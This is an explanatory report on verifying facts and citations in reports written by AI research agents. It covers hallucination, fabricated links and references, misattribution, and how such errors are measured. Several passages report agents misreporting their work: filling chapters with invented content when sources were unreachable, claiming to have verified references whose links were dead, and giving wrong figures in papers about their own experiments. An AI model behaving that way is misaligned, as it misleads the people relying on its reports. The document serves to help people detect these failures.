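# Verifying facts gathered by AI research agents before they inform safety decisions

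## How research agents produce cited reports, and what checking them involves

A research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads web pages over many steps and writes a report with citations. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. Companies often sell the service as "deep research", and *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists versions from OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit. Unlike a chatbot that runs one search and answers, an agent keeps choosing what to do next. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that selects the next action itself, instead of a human doing so, within at least one stage of the research.

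The attraction of research agents is their speed. Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *DeepResearch Bench*, a test of such agents on 100 research tasks from 22 fields, that they can turn hours of desk research into minutes. Readers would lose most of that gain if they had to redo the research in order to trust it, so checking needs to take less time than the original work. Citations are supposed to make checking faster by telling the reader where to look.

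Checking matters most for safety decisions, where acting on a false fact could harm people. Examples include a ban, a military operation, a health policy and the release of an AI system. In spring 2026, the US military made plans to act against a Chinese ship after an AI-assisted report falsely placed nuclear weapons components on board, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026).

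### From a question to a cited report

Research agents differ in their details but largely follow the same loop. In an invented example, a city council is considering whether to ban residents from charging electric bicycles inside apartment buildings, and an adviser asks a research agent how dangerous the batteries are.

The agent first plans its work by splitting the question into smaller ones, such as how many fires the batteries cause, how many people die in them, and what happened in cities that already have a ban. Many systems divide the work among several agents, each with its own instructions. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) found the same roles across the open-source systems they examined in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*: searchers that condense search results, researchers that write notes with citations, and an orchestrator that assembles the final report.

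The agent then searches. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the necessary tools to commands for searching, fetching a page and stopping. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet of a line or two. For the council's question, one snippet from a local newspaper reads, "E-bike batteries behind 30 percent of fatal fires."

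To read a source, the agent fetches the whole page. The newspaper article, from summer 2024, quotes the city's fire chief as saying that batteries caused 6 of the 20 fatal fires in the first half of that year. An agent can skip the full page and work from the snippet alone, a failure that Yu and colleagues call surface-level skimming.

After each action, the model reads the result and decides whether to revise the plan, search with different terms, open another page or stop. It may stop before the evidence is complete. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which the orchestrator moves on to writing either when it judges the evidence sufficient or when it reaches a preset limit on computing. The finished report may look much the same in both cases.

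Web pages are long, so the agents summarise them. In that same design, reader agents extract snippets and tag them with source numbers, an aggregator merges the snippets into a "mini-report", and the writer works from the mini-reports. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to the children's game of telephone, in which a whispered message changes as it passes along a line. In the council's case, the note becomes "e-bike batteries cause 30% of fatal fires", followed by the article's source number. It leaves out the six-month period and the fact that the percentage is based on six fires.

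The model then turns the notes into prose and writes in the report, "E-bike batteries now cause 30 percent of the city's fires." It has dropped the word "fatal" and added "now."

The last step is to attach citations to the sentence. Some systems keep source numbers with the notes from the start, while others add them at the end. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a separate citation agent that runs after the search is finished. The council's adviser sees two links after the sentence, one to the newspaper and one to a safety charity whose page repeats the newspaper's figure. Both links open, but neither page supports the sentence.

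### Why language models produce plausible falsehoods

The e-bike figure was wrong because of careless copying. Language models can also produce a false statement that has no source, which researchers call a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to both stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns which sequences of words are likely. It almost always gets spelling right because spelling follows patterns. Patterns don't help with a private person's birthday, so if the date appeared once or never in the training text, the model has nothing to generalise from, though any date in the right format is still plausible text. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title. Bibliographic details generally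 have a regular form but arbitrary content, which helps explain why models can invent references so fluently.

Their central result is that, leaving aside some correction terms, a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would misjudge whether statements are valid. This applies to facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes error-free training text, but real training text contains errors.

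The second stage, post-training, ought to teach the model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average, which is always better than the zero for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, each wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 70 percent sure scores better on average by saying "I don't know".

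Other explanations can be true at the same time. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites a proof that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs, and evidence that human raters, whose preferences shape post-training, favour answers that agree with them.

Searching the web helps because the model can take a fact from a page instead of reconstructing it from training. Kalai and colleagues accept that this reduces hallucination, as several earlier studies found. However, they point out that when a search turns up nothing firm, a model that has learned to guess still has the same incentive to guess, and that searching does not fix counting mistakes. Developers' instructions to agents can add to this incentive. The prompts printed in *DAGent* (2026) include the line "Assume a discoverable answer exists and exhaust all reasonable avenues." They also require the agent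 to search again wherever the evidence is weak, but some questions have no answer to find. Yu and colleagues describe how, when the report's outline calls for a passage and the search has not supplied the material, the model can fill the gap from memory.

### Five questions to ask of a claim

A claim is a single statement in a report that can be true or false and that someone can check on its own. Checking it fully means answering five questions. They are ordered so that the questions that usually take little effort come first, and so that the checker confirms a document exists before studying its author.

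1. **Does the source exist?** The checker opens the link or looks for the title in a catalogue. A page, paper or document that never existed is a fabricated reference. A dead link proves less, since real pages disappear. In the council's report both sources exist.

2. **Does the claim appear in it?** Here the checker has to read the passage and compare it with the claim word by word, including the dates and the qualifiers. Citing a real source for something it does not contain is misattribution. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, show an AI-written answer which credits the James Webb Space Telescope with the first direct image of an exoplanet, and which cites a NASA page about researchers using Webb to confirm that a planet exists. The council's sentence fails in a similar way, because the article concerns fatal fires in one half-year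 and the sentence concerns all fires.

3. **How could its author know?** This is a question about provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and whose hands it passed through. The reporter had the figure from the fire chief, and the chief had it from investigators who examined the burnt buildings. That is a good chain. A web page with the same figure and no stated origin would leave the checker nowhere to go.

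4. **Is it independent of the other sources?** Two sources are independent if they learned of a fact by separate routes, so that an error in one is not copied into the other. The charity took its figure from the newspaper. The adviser sees two links and has one source.

5. **Is the claim true, and is it still true?** Suppose that investigators later traced two of the six fires to household wiring, and that the fire department's annual report corrected the count to four of 20. Nothing in the newspaper article would reveal this. The checker has to leave the cited sources and look for later or better evidence.

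A citation that fails an early question is unreliable, but the claim it supports may still be true, because a model can attach an invented reference to a correct fact.

### Supported and true

The second and fifth questions are easy to confuse, and much of the research on citations measures only the second. The usual test comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A statement is attributable to a source if an ordinary reader would agree, at a chosen level of confidence, that "According to this source, [statement]", understood as of a given time. The test does not check whether the source is right, so *ExpertQA* (2023), a collection of questions and answers that specialists judged, labels attribution and factual correctness separately.

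In the council's case, the claim "batteries caused six of the 20 fatal fires", with a link to the newspaper, is false even though the newspaper supports it. The correct number is four, but a report that gave that number with the same link would be citing a source that doesn't support it.

In their September 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong answer at *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the confidence threshold. They list sample penalties of 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 2 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. The second penalty is wrong, because 0.75 divided by 0.25 is 3. A checker who tested attribution by comparing claims with this list would accept an agent's false report of 2 points and mark 3 as an error if another agent did the division and reported the correct value.

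### Citation recall and citation precision

Two percentages measure how well a report's citations support its claims. Citation recall is the share of claims needing support that are fully supported by their cited sources. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

A report might have 20 claims that need support and 25 citations. Twelve of the claims are fully supported, with 20 sound citations between them. Five have one citation each, to a page that doesn't support the claim. The other three have no citation.

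| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 12 supported claims out of 20 | 60% |
| Citation precision | 20 supporting citations out of 25 | 80% |

A reader who saw only the report's 80 percent precision might think that one claim in five lacks support. The true share is two in five, because precision doesn't count claims that have no citation. Recall alone can also mislead. As Liu and colleagues observe, an answer that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. They therefore combine the two in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either figure is low. For this report it is 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 69 percent.

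The results depend on how researchers count. Liu and colleagues require a source for every statement about the external world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. A looser rule reduces the number of claims that need support and can change the recall. They also let citations support a sentence jointly. If one page shows that cycling is good for the heart and another that it lowers cholesterol, a sentence that makes both points and cites both pages is fully supported, and both citations count as sound. They score whole sentences, so a sentence with three correct details and one invented one counts as a single failure, just as an entirely invented sentence does. Published figures for different agents are comparable only where the researchers counted in the same way.

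Both percentages measure support, so they bear on only the first two of the five questions. An agent would score 100 percent on both if it accurately copied one mistaken web page and linked to it after every sentence.

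## Invented references and links that lead nowhere

The first of the five questions, whether the source exists, is usually the easiest to answer, because the checker can often open the link. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports an automated check of links from ten AI systems with web search. Depending on the system, 5.4 to 18.5 percent of the links failed to open, and 3.0 to 13.3 percent had probably never led to a page.

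### How a model invents a source

A language model can invent a web address if it has to write the address out itself, whereas an ordinary program that copies the address from a fetched page can't. The model produces an address in the same way as any other text, and web addresses are full of patterns. A newspaper's might consist of the site's name, the year, the month and a few words of the headline. If the agent in the e-bike example had kept its note on the fatal fires but lost the article's address, the model could still write one with the right newspaper and month and a sensible headline, although the newspaper never published a page there. A reader who recognises the site's name may see no reason to doubt the address.

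References to papers have a regular form too. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *GhostCite* that a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*, 2023. They searched the major databases and found no such article. Every part of the reference is plausible, and the two names are common English ones.

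It is less obvious why an agent that has just searched the web would do this. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may blend the addresses of several pages it retrieved, though they could not look inside the commercial systems to check. An agent may also fill a gap in its outline from memory, as Yu and colleagues noted. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), by the electronics company Oppo's AI team, describes one such case, in which Perplexity's agent had to review 20 years of research on corrosion inhibitors for carbon steel. The agent planned 11 chapters and could not get into the bibliographic databases it needed, but filled the chapters anyway.

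Oppo's team compiled a list of 14 types of failure, called DEFT, from about 1,000 reports by research agents. Many of the reports were written for the team's own test, FINDER. The most common type, "strategic content fabrication", made up 18.95 percent of all failures, which doesn't mean that 19 percent of reports or claims were invented. This type covers made-up methods, data and case studies as well as references. The study offers no separate evidence of the intention to deceive that the name implies. In one example from The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts*, a system listed 24 references and stated that it had verified them all, but several of the links were dead.

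Requiring a minimum number of references can make invented ones more likely. One FINDER task requires at least 30 references from peer-reviewed journals. An agent that has found only 20 can reach 30 by searching further or by inventing ten. People who commission reports would do better to ask for all the good sources the agent can find, and to accept a short list.

### How often links fail

Rao and colleagues took their main data from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks for which Du and colleagues had collected answers. They tested each link in two steps.

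1. **Request the page.** A web server replies with a three-digit status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for "not found". The researchers counted a link as non-resolving if the code was in the 400s or 500s, or if the connection failed. They made an exception for 403, "forbidden", which many publishers send to automated visitors.
2. **Look for an old copy.** For each non-resolving link, they searched the Wayback Machine, a public archive of past web pages. If the archive held a copy from any date, they called the link stale, because the page had once existed. If it held none, they called the link hallucinated.

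| System | Links | Non-resolving | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (agent) | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
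| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research (agent) | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The two research agents had a combined hallucination rate of 10.7 percent, against 4.8 percent for the eight models that ran a simple search. The agents' combined rate mostly reflects Google's product at that time, because it supplied nearly three quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5 percent, lower than six of the eight search models. With only two agents in the sample, one good and one bad, the comparison is weak evidence that agents in general invent more links.

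Agents cite far more links than search models do. Google's agent gave about 113 links per task and OpenAI's about 41, while the search models gave between 3 and 24. At the measured rates, someone checking a typical report would have about 15 hallucinated links to catch if it came from Google's agent, and one or two if it came from OpenAI's.

To compare subjects, Rao and colleagues put the questions in ExpertQA to three newer models and tested 168,021 links. The share that failed to open ranged from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. In healthcare and medicine, it was 10.8 percent overall and 17.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 4.0 percent for the same model in mathematics. These figures are probably a poor measure of how often models invent links, because the researchers took the links from the search tools' records rather than from the text of the answers.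 Many of the dead links probably led to real pages that disappeared after a search engine listed them. This is still a problem for a health official, who won't be able to open about one source in ten.

### Are the rates lower bounds?

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as conservative lower bounds. The test can miss invented links because some sites answer every address with a working page, such as their home page. The Library of Congress (2022) ran into a related problem when it checked 217 addresses from one of its collections. A status code of 200 shows that some website is online at the address, but that website may not be the original one.

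The test can also err in the other direction, by counting a real page as hallucinated if it vanished before the archive saved a copy. In a footnote, the researchers concede this and argue that other errors outweigh it. One is that they left out 403 responses. But when they opened a sample of those pages in a real browser, 99.7 percent belonged to working sites, so leaving them out can have hidden few invented links.

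Gaps in the archive could inflate the measured rates of invented links, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the archive had saved 80 percent of the real pages that later disappeared. The 6.6 percent of links from OpenAI's agent that were classed as stale would then imply that 6.6 / 0.8, or about 8.3 percent, led to real pages that had gone. The extra 1.7 points would have been wrongly counted as hallucinated, and the agent's true rate of invention would be 1.8 or 1.9 percent instead of 3.5. For Google's agent, the same correction only lowers the rate from 13.3 to 12.0 percent. The rates are therefore best treated as estimates that could be too high or too low, and the low ones are the least certain.

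The zeros in the table are more persuasive. Four OpenAI models together had about 109 failed links, and the archive held none of them, which is hard to explain unless the models invented or garbled nearly all of those addresses.

The paper's abstract also gives a total of 53,090 links from DeepResearch Bench for the ten systems, but the rows of the table add up to 23,269. The researchers had the outputs of 23 systems and analysed ten. The appendix gives 53,090 as the total in a discussion of "all models", so that number almost certainly includes the 13 systems they left out. A report that cited the abstract accurately would therefore probably still give the wrong number of links for the ten systems. The researchers dropped some of the other systems for lack of data, and three because every link counted as hallucinated, which suggested that those systems had not really searched the web. The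 range of 3 to 13 percent thus applies to systems that passed this filter.

### Different remedies for stale and invented links

About two thirds of the failed links from OpenAI's agent were stale. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of the web pages that existed between 2013 and 2023 are gone. When a link is stale, a reader can often check an archived copy instead. Developers can use a fresher search index or have the agent save a copy of each page at the time it reads it. Saved copies also protect against later edits.

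Recovering a lost page can't fix an invented link, because the page never existed. The surest remedy is to stop the model from writing addresses. The program that runs the model can number each fetched page and store its address. The model then writes only the page's number after a sentence, and the program inserts the address. If the number matches no page, the program rejects it. Rao and colleagues recommend restricting links to pages actually visited, and note that WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that browsed the web, already collected its references this way.

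The restriction guarantees only that the page exists. The model can still put the wrong citation number after a sentence. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), more than 94 percent of the strongest models' links worked, but their factual accuracy was only 39 to 77 percent.

A checker who finds an invented link should treat the claim as having no source. The model may have made up the claim along with the link, and hastily replacing the link with a real page that says something similar would make the claim look better supported than it is.

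### Letting the agent check its own links

Rao and colleagues also released a small program, urlhealth, that automates their test. According to PyPI's *urlhealth* page, it gives one of four verdicts:

- **Live:** the server returns 200.
- **Dead:** the server returns 404, and the archive has a copy, whose address the program supplies.
- **Likely hallucinated:** the server returns 404, and the archive has no copy.
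- **Unknown:** anything else, including a refusal or a failed connection.

The researchers gave three models this tool and 435 questions from ExpertQA, and let them check and replace their links over several rounds. The share of non-resolving links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are 6- to 79-fold reductions. In the paper's table, however, GPT-5.1's "dead" and "likely hallucinated" links add up to 2.4 percent. The table covers all the links the models proposed, which may include some they later dropped, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. Either way, the improvement is large for a check that takes so little work.

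The tool could not classify 10 to 20 percent of the links. When the researchers opened 600 such links from their earlier test in a real browser, 11 percent were dead and 89 percent belonged to working sites, many of which had blocked the program or asked for payment. Academic publishers account for many of these refusals, so the links a person must open by hand include some of the best sources in a report on health or engineering.

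A link checker helps only if the model acts on its results. In a preliminary trial, the small model GPT-5 nano called urlhealth, received the warnings and proposed the same bad links again, for up to 14 rounds. At the end, 7.5 percent of its links were still not live. A safer design would have the surrounding program automatically remove any link that fails the check.

Automatic checks can raise false alarms too. The first version of the check in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on biomedical questions, overstated the number of invented references more than tenfold. Databases had temporarily refused some requests because there were too many, and the check had recorded each refusal as a missing paper. The fix was to retry later and count only the records that were really empty.

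### Invented papers

Many references have no link, so the checker has to search for the title. Xu and colleagues did this for 331,809 usable references, which they obtained by asking 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 papers in each of 40 areas of computer science. Their program searched academic databases and then the web, and accepted a reference if it found a title at least 90 percent similar. It rejected about half. The share of invented references ranged from 14.23 percent for DeepSeek's model to 94.93 percent for Tencent's Hunyuan, with GPT-5 at 50.92 percent. A manual check of 400 rejected references confirmed 98 percent of the rejections.

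Xu and colleagues ran the test both without and with online search, and the average rate barely changed, from 52.65 to 54.78 percent. GPT-5 did worse with search. But they controlled search through a third-party service, and they warn that this does not reflect each company's full search system. The figures are best taken as a measure of what models do from memory, not of how often an agent that opens and reads papers would invent one.

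Of the references dated 2000, 27.61 percent were invented, compared with 98.75 percent of those dated 2025. The models' training data probably contained few or no papers from 2025. Safety decisions about a new drug or a new AI system depend on work this recent. When the researchers repeated a request, real papers tended to reappear, while invented ones mostly changed. Similarly, the three chatbots in the previous section each gave a different title for Kalai's dissertation. Repeating a request is therefore a quick first test, but it can't replace searching for the paper.

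Some of these references appear in published papers. Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from leading AI and computer security conferences and found at least one invalid reference in 1.61 percent of the 2025 papers, up from an average of 0.89 percent over the previous five years. The organisers of another AI conference, ICLR 2026, rejected 647 submissions without review because of fabricated references, according to *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026).

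Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking the 2,530 references that the program flagged in the published papers. Just over half were valid. Google Scholar had an entry for one reference that they judged invalid, apparently because several papers cited the work, but the journal had never published it. A checker should therefore look for the paper itself or the publisher's page rather than rely on a catalogue entry.

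In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models detect fake references. They made 2,500 fakes by altering real references, and GPT-5.2 caught 2,284 of them with no false alarms. They also collected 467 fakes and 2,889 genuine references from real manuscripts and other scholarly sources. On this second set, GPT-5.2 caught 366 fakes but also flagged 1,379 genuine references, so nearly four in five of its alarms were false. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, fell from 0.955 to 0.331.

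When Shi and colleagues investigated the poor results through the companies' web interfaces, they found that models did not reliably search even when told to, so some of the verdicts may have been guesses based on whether a reference looked real. Their own system, which has separate steps for searching the web, searching scholarly databases and comparing the results, caught 444 of the 467 real-world fakes and raised 149 false alarms.

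Shi and colleagues also count real papers with a wrong author or identifier as "fake", but these are not fabricated references in the sense used here. Such small errors are common. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), only 50.9 percent of 2,793 generated entries were correct in every field. The DOI, a permanent code that leads to a paper online, was among the least accurate fields. If a DOI leads nowhere, the checker should search for the title and authors before deciding that the paper was invented.

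Relying on a single database can lead to the reverse mistake, flagging a real citation as invented. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested models on legal citations, including some real ones missing from CourtListener, a free collection of US court decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9 percent of the missing citations as hallucinated, while an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 10.9 percent.

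### Newer models

The models in these studies are mostly from 2024 and 2025, and the best models have improved since. *NitiBench+* (2026) asked 33 models questions about Thai law and checked every section of law they cited from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon each invented one, out of 4,940 and 3,692 respectively, while the smaller GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9 percent. Laws are a fairly forgiving test because their sections are numbered in order, so a wrong guess will often match a real section. A guessed journal article is less likely to exist.

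Agents that search also invent few references. In *OpenBioRQ*, they invented about 35 of 4,863 identifiers for papers and clinical trials, or 0.7 percent. The exception was GLM-5.1, which invented about 15 percent, mostly trial registration numbers it had supplied from memory. In one physics project described in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), all of the roughly 40 references from ChatGPT Pro 5.5 were correct in every detail.

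Newer models do not always invent fewer references, however. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared four pairs of older and newer open models on mathematical questions, without internet access. The share of references that were fake rose from 10.2 to 20.1 percent between two DeepSeek models and from 5.3 to 13.8 percent between two Kimi models. It stayed level in one pair of Qwen models and fell in the other. But the newer models cited so much more that the number of fake references per answer rose in all four pairs. The paper conjectures that training with a search tool teaches a model to cite routinely, and that the model keeps doing so when it has no search tool.

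A research agent may be more dangerous when its search fails without the user noticing. Products with web search also don't always use it. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web on 825 of them and GPT-5.3-chat on 140. If an agent logs the pages it opens, comparing the reference list with the log is quick, and any source missing from the log should be the first to check.

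Citations can be wrong even when every reference exists. In *OpenBioRQ*, 15.9 percent of the real papers and trials that the agents cited were the wrong ones for the claim.

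## Real sources that do not support the claim

Misattribution is harder to notice than a fabricated reference. The link opens and the page is about the right subject, so only someone who compares the passage with the claim will find the fault. Misattribution is also far more common in current agents. In *OpenBioRQ*, where invented references were rare, a judge read the titles and abstracts of the real papers and trials that DeepSeek-V4 cited. Only 41 percent fully supported the claim they were cited for, and another 46 percent supported part of it.

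### Forms of misattribution

Sometimes a source neither supports nor contradicts a claim. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI systems write 1,440 memos about public companies, each from the official filings for one quarter. Some memos presented events from a later period as established facts, though the filings did not address them.

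In other cases the source contradicts the claim. OpenAI's Codex wrote in three sections of a memo on Home Depot that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, although the earnings release reports a 0.8 percent increase. Claims that something is missing deserve particular suspicion, because an agent can make them without searching thoroughly. Such claims account for 132 of the 402 Codex claims that the filings contradicted.

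An agent can also copy a number correctly but attach it to the wrong quantity. Some memos treated operating cash flow and free cash flow as the same thing. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus what the company spends on buildings and equipment, so the two figures usually differ.

Dropping a qualification turns a narrow finding into a general one, as when the model in the e-bike example left out the word "fatal". *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent wrote that one AI model design is less prone to overfitting (learning the quirks of the training examples instead of the general pattern). The agent's sources showed advantages only in particular comparisons, and the design can be more prone to overfitting when training data is scarce.

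Finally, an agent may merge two or more sources into a claim that none of them makes. Another report in the same study stated that three techniques, used together, would keep very large models fast. Each technique had reduced computation in some setting, but no source had tested all three together.

A keyword search of the cited page will identify many sources that don't address the claim within seconds, but it won't catch a claim that applies a number from the page to the wrong quantity, because the search will still find the number.

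### Correct numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) measured how often unsupported numbers come from a real source that does not support the claim. It studied papers that AI agents wrote about their own computer experiments, so the source of each number is a result file the agent saved, not a web page. The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. They traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. Of the other 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six did not appear in the files at all.

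In one paper, the agent reported the baseline method's score of 0.9992 as the score of its new method. In another, it reported 1.57 as a multiplier for the cost of a quantum circuit, but the 1.57 in its files was the duration of a computing step in seconds.

The researchers deliberately sampled more of the numbers that their program could trace, so these counts don't mean that a quarter of the numbers in such papers are wrong. After they corrected for this, misattributed numbers made up 81 percent of the unsupported ones.

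The obvious automatic test, searching the result files for the number, accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers. The test would probably do better on a single web page, because result files can hold thousands of values, many of them similar. But a person who finds a matching number on a page still has to check the row label, column heading, unit and time period before accepting it.

### Working links, missing support

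*Cited but Not Verified*, from May 2026, is the broadest comparison of agents that search the web. Researchers at PricewaterhouseCoopers had 14 models write reports with citations, answering questions from two existing tests, and then examined each citation in three ways.

1. **Link works.** A program tries to fetch the page.
2. **Relevant content.** An LLM judge, which is a large language model used to score text, decides whether the page is on the same topic as the claim.
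3. **Fact check.** An LLM judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the claim with the page.

| Model | Link works | Relevant | Fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
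| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The other three models, all open ones, produced a report with valid citations for only 17 to 40 percent of the questions.

A reader who clicked on GPT-5.4's links and glanced at the pages would approve more than 90% of its citations, but fewer than half passed the fact check. This check tests whether the source supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. The scores fell further when the researchers let two of the models search more.

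The paper gives the number of questions as 130, but its results suggest that each model answered fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, succeeded on 83.3 percent of its questions, which matches 25 out of 30 but no whole number out of 130 (108 gives 83.1 and 109 gives 83.8). All 14 success rates fit a total of 30. With so few reports per model, small differences in the table could easily be due to chance, although the gap between 39 and 77 percent is probably too large for that.

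### Which way the rules push the result

Several rules of the fact check affect its scores, and they don't all push in the same direction.

Using an LLM judge probably raises these support rates. The researchers calibrated their judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments, but they neither name the model nor report how often they agreed with it. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked another LLM judge's verdicts and agreed with it 69 percent of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85 percent of the disagreements, the judge had accepted a claim that the human rejected. The judge's support rate must therefore have been about 22 percentage points higher than the humans' (31 × 0.85 − 31 × 0.15). Agreement rose to 75 percent without one system whose claims were hard to interpret.

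The scoring rule is ambiguous when a page never mentions a claim. A claim scores 1 if the page supports its facts or is consistent with them, and 0 if the page contradicts them, doesn't contain them or leaves the judge uncertain. A page that never mentions the claim is consistent with it but doesn't contain its facts, so the judge could justify either score. Accepting consistency could therefore raise the result, while scoring uncertainty as 0 lowers it.

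The way the program matches citations to sentences lowers the scores. Models often place one citation at the end of a passage, and the program applies it to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no citation. If the citation was meant only for the last sentence, the others may fail as misattributed when they are really uncited. The program also tests each citation alone, so if two pages each support half of a sentence, both citations would probably fail, whereas Liu and colleagues count such citations as sound.

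For the relevance test, the researchers cut each page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. This could lower the scores by a few points, though the opening usually shows what a page is about. They don't mention cutting pages for the fact check. If they did, those scores could be much lower, because the supporting sentence may be anywhere in a long document.

In an experiment with medical guidelines, the guidelines supported most of Claude Opus 5's claims, but the model quoted too little of the text to show this. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models 222 clinical questions and the relevant sections of four guidelines, and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0 percent of its claims. An LLM judge that saw only the question, the claim and the quotations found that the quotations fully supported 37.1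 percent of the claims and at least partly supported 97.7 percent. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share with full support rose to 85.1 percent.

Nobody has measured how large these effects are in *Cited but Not Verified*, so the range of 39 to 77 percent is only a rough estimate of support. The difference between the tests is more reliable. Every model in the table scores about 19 points or more lower on the fact-check test than on the relevance test.

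### Checking every statement against every source

When a citation fails, the agent may have found a source that supported the claim but cited a different one, or it may have found no supporting source at all. An editor can fix the first problem by changing the citation, but the second requires new research or deleting the claim. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, ICLR 2026) distinguishes the two using two grids, each with a row for every statement in an answer and a column for every source the answer lists. One grid records which sources the answer cites for each statement, and the other records which sources an LLM judge finds to support it.

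The researchers illustrate this with an answer that has seven citations. Four of them match a mark in the support grid, so the answer's citation accuracy, also called citation precision, is 4/7, or 57 percent. The grid has ten marks, so the answer could have made six more valid citations from its own sources.

They applied the method to public AI search products as they stood on August 27, 2025, using 303 questions. The abstract reports citation accuracy of 40 to 80 percent. In the full results, the research agents range from 39.3 percent for one of You.com's two agents to 79.1 percent for OpenAI's, and GPT-5 with ordinary web search scores 31.4 percent. The table lists Google's agent at 50.3 percent, but the text lists it at 40.3 percent.

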